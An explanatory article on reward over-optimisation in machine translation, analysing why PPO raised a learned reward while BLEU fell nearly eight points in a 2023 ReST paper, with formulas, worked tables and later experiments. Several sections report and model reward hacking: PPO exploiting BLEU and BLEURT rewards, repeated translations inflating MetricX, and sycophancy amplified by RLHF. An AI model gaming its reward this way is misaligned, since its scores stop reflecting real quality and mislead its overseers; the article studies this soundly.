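# Reward over-optimisation and metric drift: why online reinforcement learning can raise reward while lowering BLEU

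## How translations are scored and how models are trained on those scores

A translation model can keep improving on the score it is trained to raise while getting worse on BLEU, an older score for how closely an output matches a human translation. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which reinforcement learning raised the training score slightly while BLEU fell by nearly eight points.

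When reward rises but BLEU falls, there are two possible explanations. The model may have learned to exploit flaws in the reward, so that its translations got worse, or at least no better. Or the translations may be as good as before but worded differently from the human translation that BLEU compares them with. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how each score works and how training uses the reward.

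### BLEU and its relatives

BLEU compares a model's output with a *reference*, a human translation of the same text. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes a precision, which is the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. BLEU counts each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit known as clipping. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the the the cat mat", the third "the" isn't counted because the reference has only two, so the single-word precision is 4/5.

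BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \times \left(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped n-gram precision, $r$ is the length of the reference, and $c$ is the length of the output. Without the penalty, a model could score well by outputting only the few words it assigned the highest probability.

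The reference "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." has thirteen words, because the full stop counts as one.

| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy: "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a huge dust storm on Mars." | 12/13 | 10/12 | 8/11 | 6/10 | 1 | 76 |
| Paraphrase: "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars." | 9/11 | 5/10 | 2/9 | 1/8 | 0.83 | 27 |
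| Paraphrase: "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars." | 8/11 | 4/10 | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0.83 | 0 |

The reference, the two paraphrases and their scores come from Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*; the near copy's score follows from the same formula. One paraphrase omits the rover's name and the other omits NASA, but a reader would get much the same news from all three sentences. Their BLEU scores are 76, 27 and 0. The last score is zero because the sentence shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero.

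The formula can also give a bad translation a high score. Replacing "massive" with "huge" in the near copy removes one matching word, two matching word pairs, three triples and four runs of four. Replacing "massive" with "minor" would remove the same number of matches, so a translation that gets the storm badly wrong also scores 76.

These effects are larger when BLEU is computed on single sentences. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set before dividing, and Google Cloud warns that it performs poorly on individual sentences. Pooling removes the anomalous zero scores, but a model that habitually rewords will still match fewer n-grams across the whole set. Google Cloud's rough guide describes scores of 30 to 40 as understandable to good and 40 to 50 as high quality, so a fall of eight points is most of a ten-point band.

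BLEU is one of several *surface-overlap metrics*, which count the words or characters an output shares with a reference and contain no trained model. chrF matches short runs of characters, which suits languages whose words take many forms. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, emphasises recall. For example, ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that appear in the output.

### Learned metrics

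A *learned metric* is a neural network that predicts the rating a person would give a translation. Most of the ratings come from WMT, an annual machine translation conference that runs shared evaluation tasks. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of rating. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters give each translation a number from 0 to 100. In MQM, professional translators mark each error and its severity; a minor error generally adds 1 point and a major one 5, so a lower total is better. In ESA, expert raters mark the errors and then give an overall score out of 100. The WMT direct assessments cover nearly fifty language pairs, but the MQM ratings cover only seven, so for most languages a learned metric has to rely on the less expert ratings or on what it has learned from other languages.

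BLEURT scores a candidate translation against a reference, without using the source text. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) started with BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, and added a single layer that outputs a rating. Human ratings were scarce, often a few thousand, so they first trained the network on about 6.5 million altered copies of Wikipedia sentences, made by filling in masked words, translating sentences into another language and back, and deleting words. At this stage the network was trained to predict, among other targets, the BLEU and ROUGE scores between each sentence and its altered copy. BLEURT therefore learned partly to imitate BLEU before training on human ratings moved it away.

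COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) uses a multilingual encoder to turn the source, the translation and the reference into vectors $s$, $h$ and $r$. It multiplies $h$ by $s$ and by $r$, entry by entry, and takes the absolute differences $|h-s|$ and $|h-r|$. A small network maps these products and differences, together with $h$ and $r$, to a score. The team left out $s$ itself because it added almost nothing in early tests, and reasoned that the most important information came from the reference. They trained one version to predict MQM ratings and another to predict how much editing a translation needed, minimising the squared error in both cases. A third version learned rankings derived from direct assessments.

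Google's MetricX can score translations with or without a reference. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-25 on examples of both kinds, so one network handles both cases. They built it on Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and trained it first on direct assessments and then on a mixture of those and MQM scores. They also added artificial bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because the WMT data contained too few. Such gaps matter when a metric is used as a training target, because training can lead the translation model to produce kinds of output that no rater scored.

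*Quality estimation* (QE) scores a translation without a reference. A multilingual encoder makes this possible by placing sentences from different languages in one vector space, where a network can compare a translation directly with its source. The QE metric that comes up most often as a reward is CometKiwi, which is built on the COMET framework (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022, *CometKiwi*). *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) describes how CometKiwi's encoder converts the source and the translation to vectors, which a small network fitted to human direct assessments turns into one number. Because a QE metric needs no reference, it can score a translation of any sentence, including one that no human has translated. But it lacks the information a reference would provide, and it cannot penalise a translation for departing from the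 reference, which is the only thing BLEU penalises.

### From imitating references to raising a reward

Translation models normally begin with supervised training. Given a source sentence $x$ and its reference $y^*$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the reference more probable, one word at a time. It minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t},\, x\right)$$

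where $\pi_\theta$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, or in the language of reinforcement learning the *policy*. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed to two weaknesses. During training the model always predicts the next word after a stretch of correct human text, whereas in use it has to continue from its own words, mistakes included. And the loss judges single words, although people and metrics judge whole sentences.

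Reinforcement learning addresses both by letting the model write complete translations and scoring them. The score is the *reward*, $R(x,y)$, and training maximises its expected value:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

For one source sentence this is a sum over every possible output of its probability times its reward. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient is again an expectation over the model's own outputs:

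$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the *policy gradient*. Summing over all possible sentences is infeasible, so the algorithm samples one or a few translations, scores them, and makes each more probable in proportion to its reward. Most versions first subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average of recent rewards, so translations that score below the baseline become less probable. Without the baseline, a reward that is always positive would make even these translations slightly more probable.

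The formula never differentiates $R$, so the reward can be any number assigned to a finished translation, whether it comes from counting words, a neural network or a person. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether it matters what the reward measures, because earlier work by Choshen and colleagues had found that a constant reward helped about as much as a real one. They adapted a German–English model to a new kind of text with BLEU as the reward. BLEU rose from 20.35 to 22.62 with the plain policy gradient and to 24.53 with an average-reward baseline. A constant reward left it at 20.35, so in this setting the improvement depended on what the reward measured.

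Learned metrics have two advantages over BLEU as training rewards. BLEU gives no credit to a phrase that doesn't match the reference, so it can't distinguish a good synonym from a mistake. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) argued in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* that a learned metric gives a smoother signal in such cases and reflects human preferences. QE metrics also remove the need for translated training data. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained on roughly a thousand English sentences per target language without reference translations.

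Outside translation, the reward more often comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual steps: train a language model to follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then sample outputs from the language model and optimise it against the reward model's ratings. He describes reward models as proxies for the true objective, and learned translation metrics are proxies in the same sense.

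Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of several algorithms that put the objective into practice, alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several updates on those samples. In the version that performed best in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), PPO's training objective gives no further credit for changing an output's probability once it has moved more than about 20 per cent in the favourable direction since sampling. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward.

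Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does without that second network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it: the model produces a group of outputs for the same input, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues write the resulting advantage of output $i$, apart from a small constant in the denominator, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

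Suppose four translations of one sentence score 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.76. Their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, the same as for scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Dividing by the spread means that tiny differences in reward can affect training as much as large ones, even when they are only noise in the metric. The small constant is meant to limit this effect when the scores in a group are nearly equal.

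In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015), Shen, Cheng and colleagues sampled up to 100 candidate translations per sentence, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and minimised the expected loss over that set, with negative BLEU as the default loss. In their example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, and raising the best one's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 lowers the expected loss from −0.50 to −0.83.

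In reward-ranked fine-tuning, the model generates k translations of a source sentence, and supervised training uses the one with the highest reward as if it were a reference. Shu and colleagues list this as the simplest of the ranking objectives. The ReST method of Gulcehre and colleagues is similar, but it keeps every sample above a reward threshold and raises the threshold each round.

These methods differ in whether their training data change as the model changes. In *online* training, the current model keeps producing new outputs, the reward function scores them, and the model learns from the results. In *offline* training, the model learns from a fixed dataset. Offline training takes less compute, and Gulcehre and colleagues consider it less prone to exploiting the reward, but the dataset limits how good the model can become. ReST lies between the two. It samples a large batch of outputs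 from the current model and trains on it for several rounds before sampling again.

Both kinds of training can carry a brake. The most common one penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as, $\pi_0$:

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation, taken over the policy's own outputs, is the *KL divergence* between the two distributions. An output that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start contributes about 2.3 to the average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that the reference model is typically the base model or the supervised model. The KL penalty in the original PPO paper by Schulman and colleagues instead measures the distance from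 the policy just before each update, which keeps each update small but still allows the policy to move far from its starting point over many updates.

Even the penalty against the starting model measures only how far the trained model has moved from it. If the starting model gave "huge" and "minor" the same probability in the sentence about the storm, the penalty is the same for an equal shift towards either word. It slows harmful and harmless changes alike, so any difference in how training treats them has to come from the reward.

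### Over-optimisation, reward hacking and metric drift

*Over-optimisation* means training past the point where reward and true quality rise together. After that point, the reward, which is a proxy for quality, may keep climbing while quality stalls or falls. Sellam and colleagues warned of a milder form of the underlying problem, that a metric fitted to ratings from 2015 might fail to separate the best systems of 2019. Reinforcement learning can produce a comparable shift in outputs within a single training run.

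*Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting faults in the reward rather than by improving the output. For example, if a metric overrates long sentences, a model can raise its score by padding its translations. Hacking can start well before over-optimisation does. Padding may account for part of a gain in score while real improvements account for the rest, so average quality still rises.

*Metric drift* is a change, during training, in scores that the training does not optimise. The term does not imply that the translations have become better or worse. A model that shifts from near copies of the reference to fair paraphrases loses a lot of BLEU, as the rover sentences showed, though its translations may serve readers as well or nearly as well as before. Quality can also fall with little change in BLEU, if a model exploits its reward in ways that do not affect word overlap.

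Metric drift can occur without a reward. When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues gave their model three passes of ordinary supervised training on Yoruba, its score on chrF++, a variant of chrF, rose by 1.56 while its score on COMET-22, a later version of COMET, fell by 0.022. In their reinforcement learning runs, the larger of two models gained 0.12 on chrF++ for Yoruba and lost 0.006 on COMET-22, and the researchers interpreted the COMET-22 loss as a sign of reward hacking. That may be right, but such a small drop in one metric is weak evidence, because supervised training, which had no reward to hack, produced a larger one.

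Anyone who logs several metrics during training can see metric drift directly. Over-optimisation and reward hacking are claims about true quality, which those metrics only approximate, so a fall in BLEU can suggest either but not prove it.

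## The experiment in which BLEU fell by nearly eight points

The eight-point fall comes from a paper that Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2023. They were introducing their training method, ReST, and ran PPO on the same translation task for comparison. They report the BLEU result in one sentence. The experiment is more than three years old and its translation model was small even then, so it is useful today as a clear early example of the pattern.

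### How ReST works

ReST starts with a model that has had ordinary supervised training and alternates between two steps, Grow and Improve. In a Grow step, the model translates every source sentence in the training set many times. For German to English, it produced 100 translations of each of about 160,000 sentences, or 16 million in all. These were sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely words slightly more than the model's own probabilities do. The reward model then scored a pool made up of these samples and the original human translations.

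In an Improve step, they dropped every translation that scored no higher than a threshold $\tau$ and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The version that raised reward most minimises the usual supervised loss with a filter in front of it:

$$J(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_g}\left[\mathbf{1}\{R(x,y) > \tau\}\ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $D_g$ is the pool, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a translation above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is at least as high as the model's current average reward, imitating the translations that pass should raise that average.

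The team then raised the threshold and fine-tuned again on the smaller set that remained. They chose thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. If four translations of a sentence score 0.65, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.93, the model trains on three at a threshold of 0.7, two at 0.8 and only the last at 0.9. Each Improve step ran for 500,000 updates, and the team kept the checkpoint with the best reward. After several Improve steps, the new model can generate a fresh pool of translations and the cycle starts again.

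PPO trains on newly generated translations rather than a fixed pool. Gulcehre and colleagues ran PPO with the setup that Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022) had built for *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, in which some machines generate translations while another updates the model. The generating machines load the newest version of the model every 20 updates. ReST with four Improve steps, by contrast, makes up to two million updates on translations from a single version of the model.

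The two methods also differ in ways unrelated to how often they sample. ReST uses a translation's score only to check whether it clears the threshold, and its loss never directly lowers the probability of a bad translation. The PPO loss does, because it subtracts the average reward of the batch. ReST also keeps training on the human translations that pass the filter, while the PPO loss includes none. This could affect BLEU, which measures how closely a model's output resembles human translations. Human translations made up only about 1% of the pool before filtering, so their effect may have been small, but the comparison can't separate it from the effect of offline sampling.

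### What happened to the reward and to BLEU

The task was IWSLT 2014 German to English, a benchmark from a workshop on spoken-language translation. The reward was a reference-free version of MetricX. Gulcehre and colleagues preferred it because a reference-based metric gives higher scores to translations that resemble the reference, even when the reference is wrong or incomplete. They accepted that a reference-free metric is more open to reward hacking. The rewards below are averages over validation sentences, rescaled to 0–100.

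| Training | Average reward | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.9 | 16 million |
| Online RL (PPO) | 71.6 | 24 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 | 16 million |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 million |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 million |

The 16 million samples listed for the supervised model are puzzling, since that model trained only on the human translations. The researchers say PPO had a similar amount of data to ReST with one Grow step, but by their own count PPO had 50% more.

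BLEU on the validation set fell by nearly 8 points under PPO but did not change under ReST. Gulcehre and colleagues don't give the starting or final BLEU, or say which ReST variant they mean. In experiments by Donato and colleagues, a supervised model of similar size scored 30.1 on this benchmark's test set, and losing eight points from that score would reduce it by more than a quarter.

Alongside this loss in BLEU, PPO raised reward by only 0.7 points, compared with 6.9 for ReST, which used the same reward model and fewer samples. PPO also gained slightly less than ReST without any Improve steps, which trains on the whole pool without using the scores. That variant gained one point, perhaps only because it imitated samples drawn at a low temperature and so became less variable. The paper reports no spread across repeated runs, so PPO's 0.7-point gain could be partly chance.

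The model doesn't seem to have found an efficient way to cheat. Successful cheating should raise the reward a lot, but online RL raised it only a tenth as much as ReST did, and BLEU held steady under ReST. The model's translations may have got worse in ways that lowered the reward, while a fault in the reward metric raised it by slightly more. Or the model may have changed its wording a great deal with little effect on quality.

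### Exploitation or unstable training

Gulcehre and colleagues say only that the fall in BLEU "indicates a potential reward hacking behaviour". They are more definite in a footnote about using BLEURT or BLEU as the reward, where they noticed that PPO quickly learned to exploit the weaknesses of both, raising the reward while the quality of the output deteriorated. ReST improved those scores too. The footnote gives no figures or example translations and doesn't explain how the team judged quality. It is still the paper's best evidence for reward hacking, because when BLEU is the reward, departure from the reference can't fully explain the deterioration.

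The MetricX reward had at least one fault that PPO could have exploited. Before training, the team tested it on hand-made cases, including shuffled and repeated sentences, and found that repeating a translation sometimes raised its reward, regardless of the translation's quality. Repetition lowers BLEU sharply, because the second copy adds words but almost no matches. A model with a BLEU score of 30 would lose about eight points if it wrote a little over a third of its translations twice. Nothing in the paper indicates that the PPO model did this. Output lengths would have shown whether it did, but the team published neither lengths nor any of the model's translations.

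A second explanation is that PPO was unstable in this setup. Donato and colleagues trained translation models with sentence-level BLEU as the reward, and their PPO runs showed "catastrophic drops in performance" on the development data. They traced the problem to PPO's reward normalisation, which subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Because a batch mixes easy and hard source sentences, nearly every translation of a hard sentence gets a negative reward, even the best one available, and nearly every translation of an easy sentence gets a positive one. Training makes the model more and more certain on easy sentences and less and less certain on hard ones until it diverges.

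Donato and colleagues limited any loss in BLEU by testing the checkpoint with the highest development BLEU. Their PPO checkpoint scored 31.0 on German to English, up from 30.1. Gulcehre and colleagues chose their ReST checkpoints by reward and don't say how they chose the PPO one. If they chose it by reward too, their procedure would not have screened out checkpoints with lower BLEU.

Instability alone doesn't fully explain the result, though, because a deteriorating model should lose reward as well as BLEU, and this one gained a little reward. MetricX would have to have overrated the damaged translations. This is possible, because its ratings varied much more on translations that people scored 3 or lower out of 6 than on better ones. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the metric's training data contained mostly good translations. If an unstable run drifted into poor output, it would have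 produced the kind of translations for which the reward was least reliable, and both explanations would be partly right.

Another result on the same benchmark suggests how much a learned reward lowers BLEU when training is stable. Donato and colleagues also trained with MAD, their own online algorithm, which normalises rewards separately for each source sentence. With BLEURT as the reward, the model scored 62.3 on BLEURT and 29.5 on BLEU. With BLEU as the reward, it scored 58.6 and 32.1. Optimising BLEURT therefore left BLEU 2.6 points lower than optimising BLEU did, but only 0.6 below the supervised model. Both differences are much smaller than the fall of nearly eight points. However, BLEURT compares each output with a reference, which probably helps to keep BLEU up, so the algorithm alone can't explain the smaller loss.

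The setup also lacked a KL penalty against the starting model, the usual way to limit drift. The PPO loss that Donato and colleagues give uses clipping at 0.2 without this penalty, and Gulcehre and colleagues report no PPO settings of their own. Clipping alone would not have kept the model close to its starting point.

### What people thought of the translations

Gulcehre and colleagues collected human ratings for ReST but not for PPO, so the ratings can't show whether the PPO model's translations were worse. Raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST variant, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every ReST variant outscored the supervised model.

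The variants with the highest reward weren't the ones people liked best. Reward kept rising with a second Grow step, but people gave the best scores to models with only one. The team's explanation is that MetricX becomes less accurate as the model moves away from its initial version, so later rounds increasingly fit the metric's errors. A variant with a KL penalty did well with raters, which fits that explanation, although unlike the others, it also used a network to predict rewards.

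ReST therefore also showed signs of over-optimisation, in this case in human judgements. This weakens the conclusion that the team drew from BLEU. They argued that ReST has a lower "alignment tax" than online RL, meaning that it gives up less on other measures in return for its reward. ReST clearly did give up less BLEU. But if BLEU stayed flat across the ReST variants, as their sentence seems to imply, it did not reveal the point at which people stopped seeing improvement.

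The team sampled 200 translations per sentence from a ReST model after three Improve steps and kept the one with the highest reward. The average reward of these translations reached the maximum of 1, above that of the human references, so MetricX could no longer distinguish between the selected translations.

### Later experiments with the same ingredients

Several later experiments also train a translation model online against a learned metric. None of them repeats the 2023 run, and their results differ.

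The closest match is in *Translation with Thought* by Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026). They used GRPO to train a language model to reason before translating, and BLEU fell rapidly during training when the reward was COMET or CometKiwi alone. They call this reward hacking and say that the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. Copying source words is plainly an error, but a paraphrase may not be, and they write in the caption to the same training curves that translation quality improved under every reward they tried. To fix the problem, they added BLEU to the reward, and BLEU and the learned metrics then rose together. Rewarding BLEU directly keeps it up, so this result can't show whether the earlier fall had done any harm.

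PPO with a reference-free reward can also raise BLEU. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train T5-Large, a general-purpose pretrained model, with COMET-QE, a reference-free version of COMET, as the reward. On the IWSLT 2017 data, BLEU rose from 32.75 to 34.53 for English to German and from 41.47 to 44.56 for English to French. On a larger and noisier English–German set, BLEU fell from 35.04 to 34.21, but after the team filtered out poor sentence pairs, it rose slightly, from 35.45 to 35.96. One likely reason BLEU never fell sharply is that they generated training outputs by beam search, which looks for the most probable translations, so the model learned only from text to which it already gave a high probability.

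The same team also lowered BLEU without reinforcement learning. For English to French on the filtered WMT15 data, they took 100 candidates per sentence from the supervised model and kept the one that COMET-QE scored highest. COMET-QE rose from 13.5 to 39.1, while BLEU fell from 35.62 to 29.99. PPO in the 2023 experiment lost more BLEU with almost no gain in reward, which is another reason to doubt that efficient optimisation of the reward explains all of the fall in BLEU.

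The missing KL penalty may matter less than it seems. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained with GRPO on a reference-free reward and improved chrF++ in all 13 of their target languages. For Basque, the best score was 51.14 both with no KL penalty and with the strongest one they tried. However, they froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, which they think limited how far the model could drift. Donato and colleagues' setup had no comparable constraint.

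Even with frozen weights, one of their longer runs, scheduled for 10,000 steps, collapsed, and chrF++ for Tibetan fell from the twenties to below 2. The candidate translations of each sentence had begun to score almost the same, and the small constant in GRPO's denominator did not stop trivial differences between them from causing huge updates. The researchers blame this numerical failure for the collapse and recommend using a separate development set to decide when to stop early.

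## Why raising one score can lower another

Training on one score changes every other score that depends on the wording of the output. Whether another score rises or falls depends on how it correlates with the reward across the model's current translations. We can calculate this effect exactly if we assume that training finds the best policy for its objective, though real training only approximates that policy.

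### The policy that penalised training aims for

For a single source sentence $x$, write the weight of the KL penalty as $\beta = 1/\lambda$, so that a weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$. The policy that maximises the penalised objective $J_\beta$ is the *tilted distribution*

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}$$

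The proof in Dymetman's *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) takes one line. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log Z_\lambda - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The left side is the training objective multiplied by $\lambda$. On the right, $\log Z_\lambda$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$.

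Tilting reweights the starting model's translations, but one that the starting model would never produce stays at zero probability. If one translation's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other by 1.65 at $\lambda = 5$ and by 7.4 at $\lambda = 20$.

The formula is still a useful guide to the 2023 PPO run, although that run probably had no penalty against the starting model. Tilting a distribution by $\lambda_1$ and then tilting the result by $\lambda_2$ gives the same policy as tilting once by $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, so a long series of small steps, each kept close to the last, can produce the same policies as gradually increasing $\lambda$. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies this argument to runs that periodically replace the reference model in the penalty with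 the current policy. In theory, $k$ such rounds equal one run with the penalty divided by $k$. In the experiments, the reward matched the theory but true quality was significantly higher with the resets, so two runs can evidently earn the same reward with different outputs.

### How fast any other score moves

Let $m(x,y)$ be any other score of a translation, such as its sentence-level BLEU or a human rating. Its average under the tilted policy is

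$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[m] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\, m(x,y)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

Differentiating the numerator with respect to $\lambda$ brings down a factor of $r$, and the derivative of $Z_\lambda$ divided by $Z_\lambda$ is the average reward. The quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_\lambda[m] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r\,m] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[m] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r, m)$$

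As $\lambda$ grows, the other score $m$ rises while its covariance with the reward is positive and falls once the covariance is negative. If $m$ is the reward itself, the covariance is a variance, so the average reward can never fall. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL divergence can't fall either, because its rate of change is $\lambda$ times the same variance. There is no such guarantee for BLEU or true quality, because their covariance with the reward can be negative.

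The covariance can change with $\lambda$. Developers usually test a learned metric by its correlation with human ratings on the output of existing systems, which is evidence about $\lambda$ near zero. Much of that correlation can come from plainly bad translations, which score low on every measure. Training removes those first, and among the remaining translations the reward and the other score may be uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

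The covariance also compares different translations of the same sentence. A correlation over a whole test set partly reflects the fact that some sentences are easier than others and score higher on every metric. Training can't exploit that part, since it doesn't choose the source sentences. (BLEU adds a small complication: over a test set it pools its counts, so it isn't exactly an average of sentence scores.)

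Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the total change as well as the rate:

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[m] - \mathbb{E}_0[m] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\left(m,\ e^{\lambda r}\right)}{Z_\lambda}$$

Shapira and colleagues wanted to explain why training on human preferences can make language models more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. The right-hand side depends only on the starting model, so in principle one could predict the drift before training. This is difficult because, as they point out, a few rare outputs with very high rewards can dominate the exponential weight and reverse the sign. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that their tests confirmed the predicted direction for best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n outputs and a reward model picks one. That is an easier case than reinforcement learning because the model never changes.

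### An invented example

Suppose that a model can translate a certain sentence in only four ways. All the numbers here are invented.

| Translation | Starting probability | Reward | BLEU | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | 0.50 | 0.70 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Good paraphrase | 0.30 | 0.80 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Poor | 0.19 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 0.95 | 2 | 0 |

The reward has one serious fault, in that it gives its highest score to a worthless output. The fault hardly shows at the start, because the model produces that output once in a hundred times. On the starting model's translations, the reward has a correlation of 0.85 with true quality and 0.54 with BLEU. Applying the tilt gives these averages:

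| $\lambda$ | KL | Reward | BLEU | True quality | Cov(reward, BLEU) | Cov(reward, quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 29.4 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 30.7 | 0.87 | −0.25 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 28.1 | 0.85 | −0.69 | −0.011 |
| 20 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 18.7 | 0.61 | −1.14 | −0.036 |

Reward, BLEU and quality all rise at first, because the policy becomes less likely to produce the poor translation. By $\lambda = 5$ that translation's probability has dropped from 19% to 4%, and most of the remaining shift in probability is from the near copy to the paraphrase, which has a higher reward but a lower BLEU. BLEU peaks at about $\lambda = 3.5$ and quality at about $\lambda = 6$.

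At $\lambda = 10$, BLEU is lower than at the start, but quality is much higher. Anyone who judged the run by BLEU would reject a model that translates better than the one it started from. The reward rises throughout, but by $\lambda = 20$ BLEU and quality have both collapsed because the exploit now makes up 35% of the output.

Removing the exploit and rescaling the other three probabilities shows how much of the BLEU loss is harmless. At $\lambda = 20$, BLEU would then be 27.8, about two points below its starting value, and quality would be 0.94. The exploit therefore accounts for most of the eleven-point fall. A researcher who checked 100 translations from the starting model for problems would have a 37% chance of never seeing the exploit.

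### The eight-point fall compared with the formula

The change in BLEU per point of reward is the rate for BLEU divided by the rate for the reward, $\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(r,m)/\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$. This is the slope of the line that best predicts BLEU from the reward, and its size can't exceed the standard deviation of BLEU divided by that of the reward. In the invented example, with the reward on a scale of 0 to 100, BLEU falls by about 1.4 points per point of reward between $\lambda = 10$ and $\lambda = 20$. The 2023 PPO run lost nearly eight points of BLEU while its reward rose by 0.7, a loss of about 11 points of BLEU per point of reward.

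A rough check against another result from the same experiment suggests that a ratio of 11 is impossible. When Gulcehre and colleagues kept the best of 200 translations from a ReST model, the average reward reached 100, at least 17 points above the model's ordinary average. The highest of 200 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the reward's standard deviation among translations of one sentence was probably 6 points or more. A ratio of 11 would then require BLEU to have a standard deviation above 60, but the standard deviation of a score between 0 and 100 can't exceed 50.

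The estimate is inexact because it uses the spread from a ReST model and assumes a roughly normal distribution. But it suggests that the PPO run did not follow the tilted path, and that much of the change in the model's output did not increase the reward.

### Lucky errors, unfamiliar outputs and real trade-offs

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it, the mildest of which is the *regressional* variant. If a reward equals true quality plus random error, choosing outputs with high rewards favours those with positive errors, so the chosen outputs are worse than their rewards suggest. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the fraction of a gain in reward that reflects better quality is, on average, the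 variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the error variance is half that of quality, this fraction is two-thirds.

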